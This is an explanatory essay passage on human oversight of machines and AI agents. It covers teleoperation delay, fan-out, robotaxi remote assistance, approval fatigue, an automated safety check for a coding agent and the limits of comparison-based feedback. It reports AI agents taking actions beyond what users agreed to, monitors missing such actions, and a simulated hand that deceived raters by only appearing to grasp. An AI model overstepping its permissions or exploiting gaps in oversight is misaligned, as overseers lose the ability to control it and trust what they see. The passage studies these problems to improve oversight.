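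Rakita and colleagues conclude that people adapted to slowness but found no adequate strategy for latency. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which operators coped with delays several times longer. Rakita's participants did stop and start more as latency rose, but this didn't help them enough.

One reason may be the time limit, since move-and-wait keeps movements accurate by taking longer. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) asked people to guide a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Beyond about 1.5 seconds, people moved and paused, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. When the researchers set a pace that ruled out pausing, accuracy fell substantially at those delays, and some people couldn't finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

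Time pressure is probably not the whole explanation. Thirty waits of 750 milliseconds add only 22.5 seconds, plus reaction times, so someone who moved and waited efficiently might have cleared up two toys within a minute. But the participants had little practice, and a short delay can be hard to recognise. Two of McCandlish's operators insisted that a 0.27-second delay did not exist. Early in training, operators also confused delay with the sluggishness of a heavy object, which calls for a different response. People naturally stop and look when they meet an obvious delay of three seconds, but a half-second delay may spoil continuous steering without being long enough to make them stop trying to steer.

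### Working from snapshots

Move-and-wait also reduces how much video the operator needs. Someone who waits for the picture to settle before each move mainly uses the last moment of each wait. McCandlish tested this by showing operators the screen for only 0.6 seconds out of every 4.3. The three operators, including McCandlish, had instructions to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry.

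In McCandlish's study, operators took 18 to 44 percent longer to finish with intermittent vision than with continuous vision across the nine combinations of delay and weight. They also needed 3 to 11 percent more commands with light objects and 19 to 24 percent more with the heaviest and most sluggish object. McCandlish concluded that intermittent vision did not seem to impair performance, which is mostly right for the number of commands but not for completion time.

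Even so, the screen was dark for about six-sevenths of the time, and the loss was small by comparison. In another test, McCandlish replaced the brief moving views with still pictures. An experienced operator took practically the same time with either (128 and 127 seconds). A beginner took 176 seconds with stills and 140 with moving views, but did the runs with stills first and may have improved by the second set.

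The conditions favoured snapshots because the scene was flat, so the operator had no depth to judge, and nothing moved unless the operator moved it. Black's students judged depth by rocking the gripper and watching the picture change, which they could not have done with one picture every four seconds. In the coffee cup example, occasional snapshots would probably be enough to steer around a laptop but not to avoid a colleague's moving elbow.

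### Controls that move a few dimensions at a time

Mode switching, the usual workaround for a two-axis joystick, takes more effort when the device controls fewer axes. Suppose the cup's owner has a device that moves the arm along one axis at a time. To go diagonally around the laptop, they move the cup forward, switch modes, move it sideways, and switch back, so the path becomes a staircase. Smaller steps would bring it closer to the diagonal, but each one requires another switch. The owner can only approximate a smooth curve, and has to decide how much smoothness is worth the effort.

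Even controls that allow combined movement may discourage it. McCandlish's operators had a separate knob for each direction and could have turned both at once, but they tended to avoid it. Black's students used a control arm that moved like their own arms, and they combined dimensions without thinking about it.

The sip-and-puff device is among the narrowest controls in everyday use. It lets people with severe motor impairments operate a wheelchair or a robot by breathing through a straw. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) used a version with four signals: a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff. Two signals moved the robot forward or backward along the current dimension, and the other two switched to the next or previous mode. Each signal carries at most 2 bits, and the operator has to use some of them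 to set how the robot interprets the others.

A pilot study compared this sip-and-puff device with a joystick and a head array, which is operated by head movement. The joystick and head array normally offer more dimensions of control. When the researchers limited both to the sip-and-puff's commands, people performed worse with them, and results were similar across the three devices. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the narrow set of commands, and a better sensor in the straw would not remove it.

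Controls with fewer dimensions can also help operators, if those dimensions suit the task. In *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks* (2019), Mower, Merkt and colleagues had 21 people point a robot arm at targets on a screen, a stand-in for spraying concrete onto a tunnel wall. With one set of controls, people drove each joint separately. With another, they chose only where to point, in two dimensions, and the robot kept the right distance and angle. People generally performed best with controls that had few dimensions and matched the task, and they preferred them.

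This works because the designers already knew what the operator wanted in the dimensions they removed, which was for the sprayer to face the wall. A two-dimensional control that keeps the coffee cup upright would also make the owner's job easier, but the owner couldn't use it to tip an empty cup over the sink.

### The signal meant and the signal sent

With a narrow device, a small slip can have a large effect. A puff that is slightly too soft may move the robot when the user wanted to change modes. Most shared-control systems treat whatever the device registers as what the user meant. Gopinath and colleagues separate the two. In their model, the user wants some action *a*, such as switching modes. The user then intends a signal *i*, such as a hard puff, and the device measures a signal *m*, which may be different. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action once the device has measured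 a signal:

*P*(*a* | *m*) ∝ *P*(*a*) · Σ *P*(*m* | *i*) *P*(*i* | *a*)

The sum runs over all the signals the user might have intended. *P*(*i* | *a*) allows for users who forget which signal produces which action, and *P*(*m* | *i*) allows for breaths that don't match the intended signal. *P*(*a*) is the prior probability that the user wanted that action.

In a simplified case, a hard puff switches modes and a soft puff moves the robot forward. The robot has reached a corner, where the user will want to switch modes 90 percent of the time. The user mixes up the two signals 10 percent of the time. The device registers an intended hard puff as soft 20 percent of the time, and an intended soft puff correctly 90 percent of the time. It now measures a soft puff.

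If the user wanted to switch modes, the chance that the device would register a command to go forward is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.27. If the user wanted to go forward, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.83. Multiplying these by the prior chances of 0.9 for switching and 0.1 for going forward gives 0.243 and 0.083. The probability that the user wanted to switch modes, even though the device registered a command to go forward, is 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.083), or about 75 percent.

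The researchers estimated these probabilities separately for each of ten people. They tested memory by showing a picture of an action and asking which signal would produce it, and breath control by naming a signal and asking the person to produce it. The system stepped in only when the inferred signal differed from the measured one and the remaining uncertainty was below a set threshold. One version blocked the suspected mistake, and the other replaced it with the inferred signal.

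The ten people then steered a simulated robot along paths marked on a screen, moving it in two directions and rotating it, one dimension at a time. There were 360 trials of up to 50 seconds each, a third of them without help. Every path required five mode switches. Without help, people used up to three times as many, even in trials they completed. Both kinds of help kept the number at five.

Blocking mistakes nevertheless made people slower than giving them no help. The three modes formed a cycle, so two switches in one direction had the same effect as one in the other. Without help, someone who switched the wrong way could reach the right mode by switching that way again. With blocking, repeating the wrong switch did nothing, so they had to stop and work out the right one. Replacing mistakes gave the shortest times and the most completed trials, and people strongly preferred it. They also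 rated blocking easier to use than no help, even though it slowed them down. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that blocking could be useful for training because it forces people to learn the correct signals.

The results depend heavily on *P*(*a*). The path was on the screen and the software had the best next action at every point, so any departure from it was probably a slip. At a real desk, the owner might deliberately stop the cup short to let someone reach across. A system that assigned a high probability to the usual route could treat that as a mistake and overrule it. The uncertainty threshold wouldn't prevent this, because the system's uncertainty would be low even though its guess was wrong. Correcting slips this way can make unusual intentions harder to express, although it makes ordinary ones easier.

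### Surfaces that guide the hand

Guidance can also reduce the effects of delay. Rosenberg (1993), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, compares a virtual fixture to a ruler, which lets people draw a straight line faster and with less attention. A virtual fixture helps a remote operator in the same way. It is a surface that the operator can see or feel but that does not exist where the robot is. Because it is on the operator's side of the link, contact with it is immediate, however long the delay.

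In Rosenberg's experiment, six people wore a frame that measured their arm movements, and a robot across the laboratory copied the movements of their right hands to move a peg from one hole to another. They watched through video delayed by 0, 250 or 450 milliseconds. Rosenberg used real acrylic sheets as surfaces that people could feel but not see, to avoid the limitations of the force-feedback hardware of the time.

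One arrangement was a flat surface on which people rested their unused left hand, to help them judge where things were. Another had a diagonal wall that guided the right hand toward the target hole and a second wall that stopped it in front of the hole. In the last, two slanted walls replaced the stop and funnelled the peg toward the hole. Average movement times in seconds were:

| Arrangement | No delay | 250 ms | 450 ms |
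|---|---|---|---|
| No surfaces | 1.27 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| Rest for the left hand | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
| Guide and stop | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Guide and funnel | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

Without surfaces, people were 36 percent slower with a delay of 250 milliseconds and 44 percent slower with 450. With the guide and funnel, they were only 4 and 2 percent slower, and even at the longer delay they were faster than they had been unaided with no delay. The left-hand rest helped somewhat at 250 milliseconds, but at 450 the slowdown was 43 percent, almost the same as without it. Most of the benefit therefore came from guiding the movement.

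Rosenberg argues that virtual fixtures suit unfamiliar places because they don't require a detailed model of the remote site. That is true of a ruler, but the most effective surfaces in this experiment were built around the target hole. They supplied precise information that the operator would otherwise have had to get from the delayed picture. The same walls would have guided the peg to the wrong place if the operator had wanted a different hole. The task was also simple, since the robot held the peg at a fixed angle and moved it only in a horizontal plane. To use a funnel at a cluttered desk, a system would first have to find out or infer where the operator wanted to put the cup.

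### What gets through

Delay and narrow controls affected goals and the order of steps least in these experiments. Black's students stacked their blocks, and most of the people with the sip-and-puff device could reach the target given enough switches. Carrying an object to roughly the right place needs few bits, and the operator can send them one after another. But the experimenters had assigned the goals, so the results show that people can carry out a goal through a poor interface, not that a machine could work out the goal from their commands.

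Since goals and order get through comparatively well, an operator can send those and leave the precise work to the machine. McCandlish tested this with three automatic routines, which picked up the block, found the hole, and lowered the block into it. The operator decided when to start each one. At a delay of 12.8 seconds, one operator's average fell from 24 commands to 16, and the other's from 30 to about 21. The first operator took longer, 286 seconds instead of 230, and the second took about the same time as before, but both said the task was much easier. In the Air Force's edition of the study, McCandlish (1967) adds that operators tended to want to watch while a routine ran, simply to be confident that it was doing what they had intended.

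Delay badly reduces precision, but an operator can usually recover it by taking more time. The ability to move along several axes at once depends more on the controls. Black's students kept this ability despite a long delay, while a person using a one-axis device loses it even without delay. Extra time only partly makes up for this loss, because switching between axes more often makes the steps in the path smaller but doesn't produce a curve.

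Timing is the hardest to recover, because waiting for feedback disrupts it. Blocks stay where they are while the operator waits for a picture, but a one-metre pole that has begun to fall leans about four times as far after a delay of 450 milliseconds, and a colleague may have put a hand in the cup's path. Even at an empty desk, move-and-wait hides the pace the operator would have chosen. An owner who wants the cup to move quickly over open desk and slowly near people will move it in short steps everywhere, so an agent that learned from a recording of the session would find no difference in speed between the two areas.

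## How one overseer's attention is divided among many agents

Black's students spent much of each delayed trial holding still until the picture caught up. They could in principle have used those waits to steer a second robot. Similarly, while one agent works without help, its overseer could attend to another. How many agents one person can oversee depends on how long each runs alone and how much attention it needs when it stops.

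### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can work usefully while its user ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it going again. One robot takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the user's attention, and the number of robots that would take up all of it is the fan-out:

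fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm works alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of attention (its interaction time). It takes up a fifth of its owner's time, so the owner could run five arms. Doubling the neglect time would raise the fan-out to nine, and so would halving the interaction time, so a better interface can raise the fan-out as much as a more capable robot can.

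Interaction time is hard to measure directly because it includes looking and planning as well as moving the stick. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore calculate it from the time a robot stays active and the fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can keep busy. If each robot stays active for 75 seconds per instruction and one person can keep five of them busy, each instruction must take about 15 seconds of attention.

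The formula treats the two times as independent, which is doubtful when the overseer has to check what the agent did. If every minute of solo work takes 15 seconds to check, an arm that runs alone for ten minutes needs two and a half minutes of attention afterwards, so the fan-out is still five.

### Waiting for the overseer

The owner can help five arms without delay only if they stop one after another. If the time an arm works alone and the time it needs help instead vary randomly around their averages of 60 and 15 seconds, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 19 seconds per request. That is longer than the help takes, even though the owner is idle a fifth of the time. With three arms, the wait falls to about 7 seconds, but the owner is idle 45 percent of the time.

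In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied the delays that occur when one person supervises several simulated drones. A drone may wait while the operator works out what it is doing and needs, while it is queued behind another drone, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs anything.

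A simple way to account for these waits is to add them to the interaction time. Without them, the owner can oversee 60/15 + 1, or five, arms. If the owner needs another 5 seconds per visit to remember what an arm was doing, the number falls to 60/20 + 1, or four. If each arm also loses 10 seconds in the queue, it falls to 60/30 + 1, or three. This last adjustment is rough because the owner is busy with another arm during that wait.

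Cummings and Mitchell's predictions of how many drones one person could manage fell by up to 67 percent when they included the time drones spend waiting for the operator. Most of that delay came from the operator's loss of situation awareness. They also tested management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator objects. Drones should spend little time queueing under this arrangement, but loss of awareness still cut the predicted number by 36 percent.

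### Workload and lost awareness

An overseer can become overloaded before their time runs out. The most common way to measure this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, and rate their performance from good to poor. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of these six scales, they pick the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it.

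Suppose the owner of the five arms gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 |

The weighted average is 75. Some researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which here is 58. Both averages cover the whole session, so a minute of panic may not show up in an otherwise calm hour. A low score can also mean that the overseer found the work easy because they approved everything without reading it.

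People who have little to do face a different problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that took over varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make their next decisions than people who had worked without it. Those under full automation understood their situation least. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but had less idea what those facts meant for the task, so putting more data on the screen would probably not have helped them much.

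*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the general problem. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator has to step in when something unusual happens, but gets little practice, so their skills and knowledge fade. They also need to know what the process has been doing. An overseer who switches between five arms has a few seconds to find out, whereas the operators of manually run plants that Bainbridge described would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

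### Remote assistance for driverless cars

One person oversees far more than five vehicles in a driverless taxi fleet. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person. If the whole fleet were driving at once, each car could get at most 84 seconds of human attention per hour on average.

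The actual fan-out is impossible to work out from public figures, because it depends on how often the cars need help. Senator Edward Markey put that question to seven companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to answer it, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports. They were more open about what remote staff can do and, in most cases, about latency:

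| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
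| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Half a second of latency badly disrupted people steering Rakita's robot arm by hand. Latency should matter less for a Waymo car because the car runs its own control loop. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds". Most of that time must go to finding a free human agent and waiting for that person to read the request and decide. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

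All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles can reject bad advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. This is a useful safeguard when the suggestion is a path, because the vehicle can check the path against its sensor data, but it is much weaker when the vehicle has requested help with something it could not identify.

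On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has not yet determined the cause.

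The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a fraction of a second of latency seems unlikely to explain the agent's mistake, though Markey's office asks whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. The interface let one word from the agent override the car's initial caution, and the car had no independent way to detect the mistake.

Many cars can also ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed replies and added to congestion. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview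 of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Staffing that suits an ordinary day can therefore fail when one event affects the whole fleet. The fan-out formula also assumes that each agent's work is separate, but some of the stranded cars were blocking other Waymo cars. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

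California has since set licensing and training standards for remote staff. From July 2026, companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. This limits how long emergency services wait, but a firm that moves staff to the phones during a blackout may leave its cars waiting longer for help.

### Approving what software agents do

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent.

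In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with more than 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

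That pattern could mean they had learned when the agent needed them. But people who approve each step can stop the agent by saying no, so they would probably interrupt more once they stopped approving each step, even if their judgement stayed the same. Anthropic adds that part of the shift may come from people changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had.

The agents' longest stretches of working alone also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. By the fan-out formula, one person could run ten agents if each worked alone for 45 minutes and then needed 5 minutes of attention. In practice, that person would also have to find out what each agent had done in those 45 minutes.

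### What an approval conveys

If users approve 93 percent of requests and every click correctly separates what they want from what they don't, a click carries about 0.37 bits on average. A click made out of habit carries none, because it would have been the same whatever the request was. The approval rate does not show whether users are clicking out of habit, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

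Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully 1,053 paid testers reviewed permission requests. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

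Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and reviewers approve 97 percent of the safe commands and 86.4 percent of the dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent. Anyone relying on that approval learns almost nothing about whether the command is safe, even though a person has formally checked it.

The testers were working in a test environment, and developers might take more care with their own code. Data from real use show a similar but less clear pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with an automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

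Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by moving most of the decisions to that automated check, called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced its launch in March 2026, and it became the default for individual and team plans in August. A second AI model reviews actions that could do real damage. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test.

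The check did less well on subtler cases. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite its history. This is a loss in the command channel because the user did not say how far the permission extended, so the reviewing model had to infer it.

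### Fewer and better-chosen questions

Asking people for approval can still be useful, even though constant requests wear them out. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a single command. At those rates, a decision on a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits of information, and a decision on a command up to 0.19. Some rejections may be changes of mind, but the agent needs to know about those too.

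Plans probably get more scrutiny partly because the overseer's knowledge is better suited to judging them. A user can tell whether a plan does what they wanted, but to judge a single command they may need to know which files it touches and who else depends on those files. Similarly, the owner of the coffee-carrying arm can easily say whether it should go behind the laptop or wait for a colleague to move, but would struggle to approve each turn of its elbow joint.

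Making requests less frequent is not enough. Even early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so they would still miss most of the danger if they received fewer requests in the same form. The Austin agent also had only one short question to answer about that bus. And the findings on out-of-the-loop performance suggest that an overseer who is consulted only occasionally will know less about the situation when a question arrives.

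A question can supply some of that missing context. Motional's cars stop, describe the situation and propose a plan, which a remote operator can approve or replace with another path. The operator has something specific to judge and can do more than answer yes or no. But the car still has to detect that it needs help. Any system that asks questions this way must identify which decisions matter, because the overseer can't weigh in on those it fails to flag.

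Overseers can make some of that choice themselves. Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually runs three or four agent sessions at once in auto mode and checks on them when needed. When an agent reviews other people's code on Kai's behalf, Kai goes back to checking each review before it goes out.

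## What comparisons leave out

Much of the feedback used to train AI systems comes from raters comparing two behaviours, rather than judging a single action as a user does when approving or rejecting a command. A comparison records which behaviour the rater preferred but not by how much, and it can reflect only what the rater saw and knew at the time.

### Order without size

Suppose a chatbot has to answer ten requests in a single style. Style A is better by 1 point on nine of them, and style B is better by 100 points on the tenth, perhaps because it catches a dangerous drug interaction. A careful rater who compares the styles on every request prefers A nine times out of ten. A reward model that scores the two styles from these pooled comparisons gives A the higher score, so training pushes the chatbot toward A, even though switching to B would lose 9 points and gain 100.

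If B's advantage on the tenth request were 1 point instead of 100, the rater would give the same ten answers, but A would be the right choice. No way of processing the answers can get both cases right. Adding a thousand careful raters would not help, because they would all give the same answers. The answers record which option is better on each request (ordinal information, as economists call it) but not by how much (cardinal information).

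The loss arises only because the chatbot must use one style for every request. If it could use A for the first nine requests and B for the tenth, the rater's answers would give it all the information it needed.

### Requests as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use voting theory to work out how large this loss can become. They assume that initial training gives a language model a set of strategies, such as working through a problem slowly or answering directly, and that later training changes only which strategy it uses for which request. The strategies are treated as candidates in an election and the requests as voters, which rank the strategies by how well each would answer them. If the language model can't tell two requests apart, it has to treat them alike, much as everyone in an electoral district gets the same representative.

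Standard RLHF then amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival ranked below it. Zhao and colleagues give an example with three requests and three strategies. These values fit it:

| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
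| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy A wins the count, although C has the highest total value. C is never the best on any request but is always close. If C were worth 0.1 on each request instead of 0.9, the rankings and points would stay the same, and A would be the best choice.

A better counting rule would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method that relies on comparisons alone, there is some set of values under which the method does badly. The best model it could have produced is better than the one it does produce by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the method can ask for unlimited, error-free comparisons as it goes. The proof assumes only that there are far more possible requests than strategies, and far more requests than the model can tell apart.

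A simplified case with 100 strategies and 100 requests that the model cannot tell apart shows where the square root comes from. The requests form ten groups of ten, and a different strategy ranks first in each group. In the one important group, the top strategy is worth 1 per request and the others almost nothing. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01 per request, with tiny differences that determine the ranking. Over all 100 requests, the important group's top strategy is worth 10.9 and any other strategy about 0.9. The model cannot learn from comparisons which group is the important one. The safest method is to pick one of the ten top strategies at random, which is worth 1.9 on average, so the best choice is 5.7 times better. With 400 strategies and twenty groups of twenty requests, the small value drops from 0.01 to 0.0025 so that each request's values still add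 up to about 1, and the best choice is then 10.7 times better than a random pick from the top strategies.

The theorem shows that such values exist, but not that they are common. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning is a real example. Models trained to reason often backtrack, meaning they stop and reconsider a step. The vast majority of backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers served no purpose, but a model can't reliably predict when backtracking will help. The researchers chose 50 problems and two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. A language model standing in for a human rater preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

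Backtracking could thus narrowly lose most comparisons but occasionally correct an answer that would otherwise be wrong. The test left out those cases because it used only pairs in which both answers were correct. Ordinary training data would include some of them, and whether training suppresses backtracking depends on how many.

### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only comparisons can always produce the model a developer prefers. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any such method gives them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. This can happen even when raters don't disagree with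 each other, because each developer trains only on their own preferences.

Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, though no money changed hands. They reported that this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. To put the raters on a common scale, the researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. This assumes that all five raters' preferences are equally strong overall, which the researchers can't verify from the amounts alone.

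In one experiment, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which model they preferred as a whole. Over 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. In those, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 92 percent of the time and the comparisons 33 percent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as acceptable when the rater had no preference.)

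The researchers also trained a chatbot model on the full set of judgements and tested it on pairs it had not seen:

| How often the model favoured the better answer | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amount raters would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

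Including the amounts barely changed the model's overall accuracy, but it changed which pairs the model got right, and the model did worse on style. The theory predicts this shift, although the gains in this test are modest.

A developer may not need to ask raters how much better one answer is for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result from voting theory in which a few questions about magnitude keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor. The number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They also suggest telling raters to call two answers equal unless one is much better, which would help only where a coarse notion of success is enough.

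### Raters who want different things

Pooling the answers of people who disagree causes a further loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as distortion, which is the highest average benefit a model could give its users divided by the average benefit the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that every rater values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the usual model of comparisons, with reliability *β*. At *β* = 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

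Suppose a fifth of the raters value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, perhaps because it is the only one in their language. The other raters value that answer at 0 and all the rest at 0.1. When it is compared with another answer, the minority almost always choose it, while the majority reject it only 62 percent of the time because they care so little. It therefore wins about half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so they all look equally good. But the minority's answer is worth 0.2 on average, and the others are worth 0.08. If each rater provides one comparison, even an infinite number of raters can't reveal which answer is most valuable.

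Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) · (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*)

when each rater gives a single comparison and there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 at *β* = 5 and 5 at *β* = 10. Standard RLHF can do worse. For large *β* its worst-case distortion is at least about *β*, and it can grow exponentially with *β* when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst case. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time.

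The loss increases with *β*, so it is worst when raters choose most decisively. In the example, the majority's weak preference was visible only because it made their choices inconsistent. If they had rejected the minority's answer every time, their preference would have looked as strong as the minority's.

### Whether inconsistency reveals strength

Inconsistent choices might supply the missing information about how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, since the usual model of comparisons converts the frequency of each choice into a gap between scores. Gölz and colleagues agree that this works for one person who compares the same answers many times, if that person's choices follow the model. Zhao and colleagues' square-root theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes perfectly consistent raters.

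In the ten-request example, a rater with *β* = 1 would choose style A about 73 percent of the time on each of the first nine requests and almost never on the tenth. To justify style B, the developer would have to show that its advantage on the tenth request exceeds 9 points. At a gap of 9 points, the rater would choose A about once in 8,100 comparisons, so the developer would have to repeat that comparison many thousands of times to measure the gap. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers. A reward model can estimate frequencies by grouping similar requests, but grouping the tenth request with the other nine would again hide its importance.

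How often raters prefer one answer to another is also an unreliable guide to how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose either improvement nearly every time, so the usual model gives both the same weight. Raters may also choose inconsistently when the choice matters a great deal, for example when they can't tell which of two drug doses is safe.

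Zhao and colleagues add that the inference depends on the exact rule that links strength of preference to how often people choose an answer. If people choose each answer in proportion to its value, someone who values two answers at 0.9 and 0.3 picks the first 75 percent of the time, but so does someone who values them at 0.09 and 0.03. The frequencies show the ratio between the two values, but not whether one request matters ten times more than another. Under this rule, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies, provided that some requests can matter more than others overall. Designers can therefore recover strength from inconsistency only if they already know how the two are related, which they can't easily learn from comparisons alone.

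Whitfill and Slocum also object to the usual model because they say it implies that raters' amounts follow a bell-shaped curve called a logistic distribution, and their raters' amounts don't. This objection is weaker because the model describes how a person's choice between two particular answers varies when repeated, not how gaps vary across thousands of different pairs.

### Behaviour the rater cannot see

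The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object in 2017 exploited a different weakness. The raters had a clear preference but couldn't see well enough to tell whether the hand had grasped the object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases in general in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value given that belief. If training ignores the difference between what happened and what the rater saw, it rewards whatever looks best to the rater.

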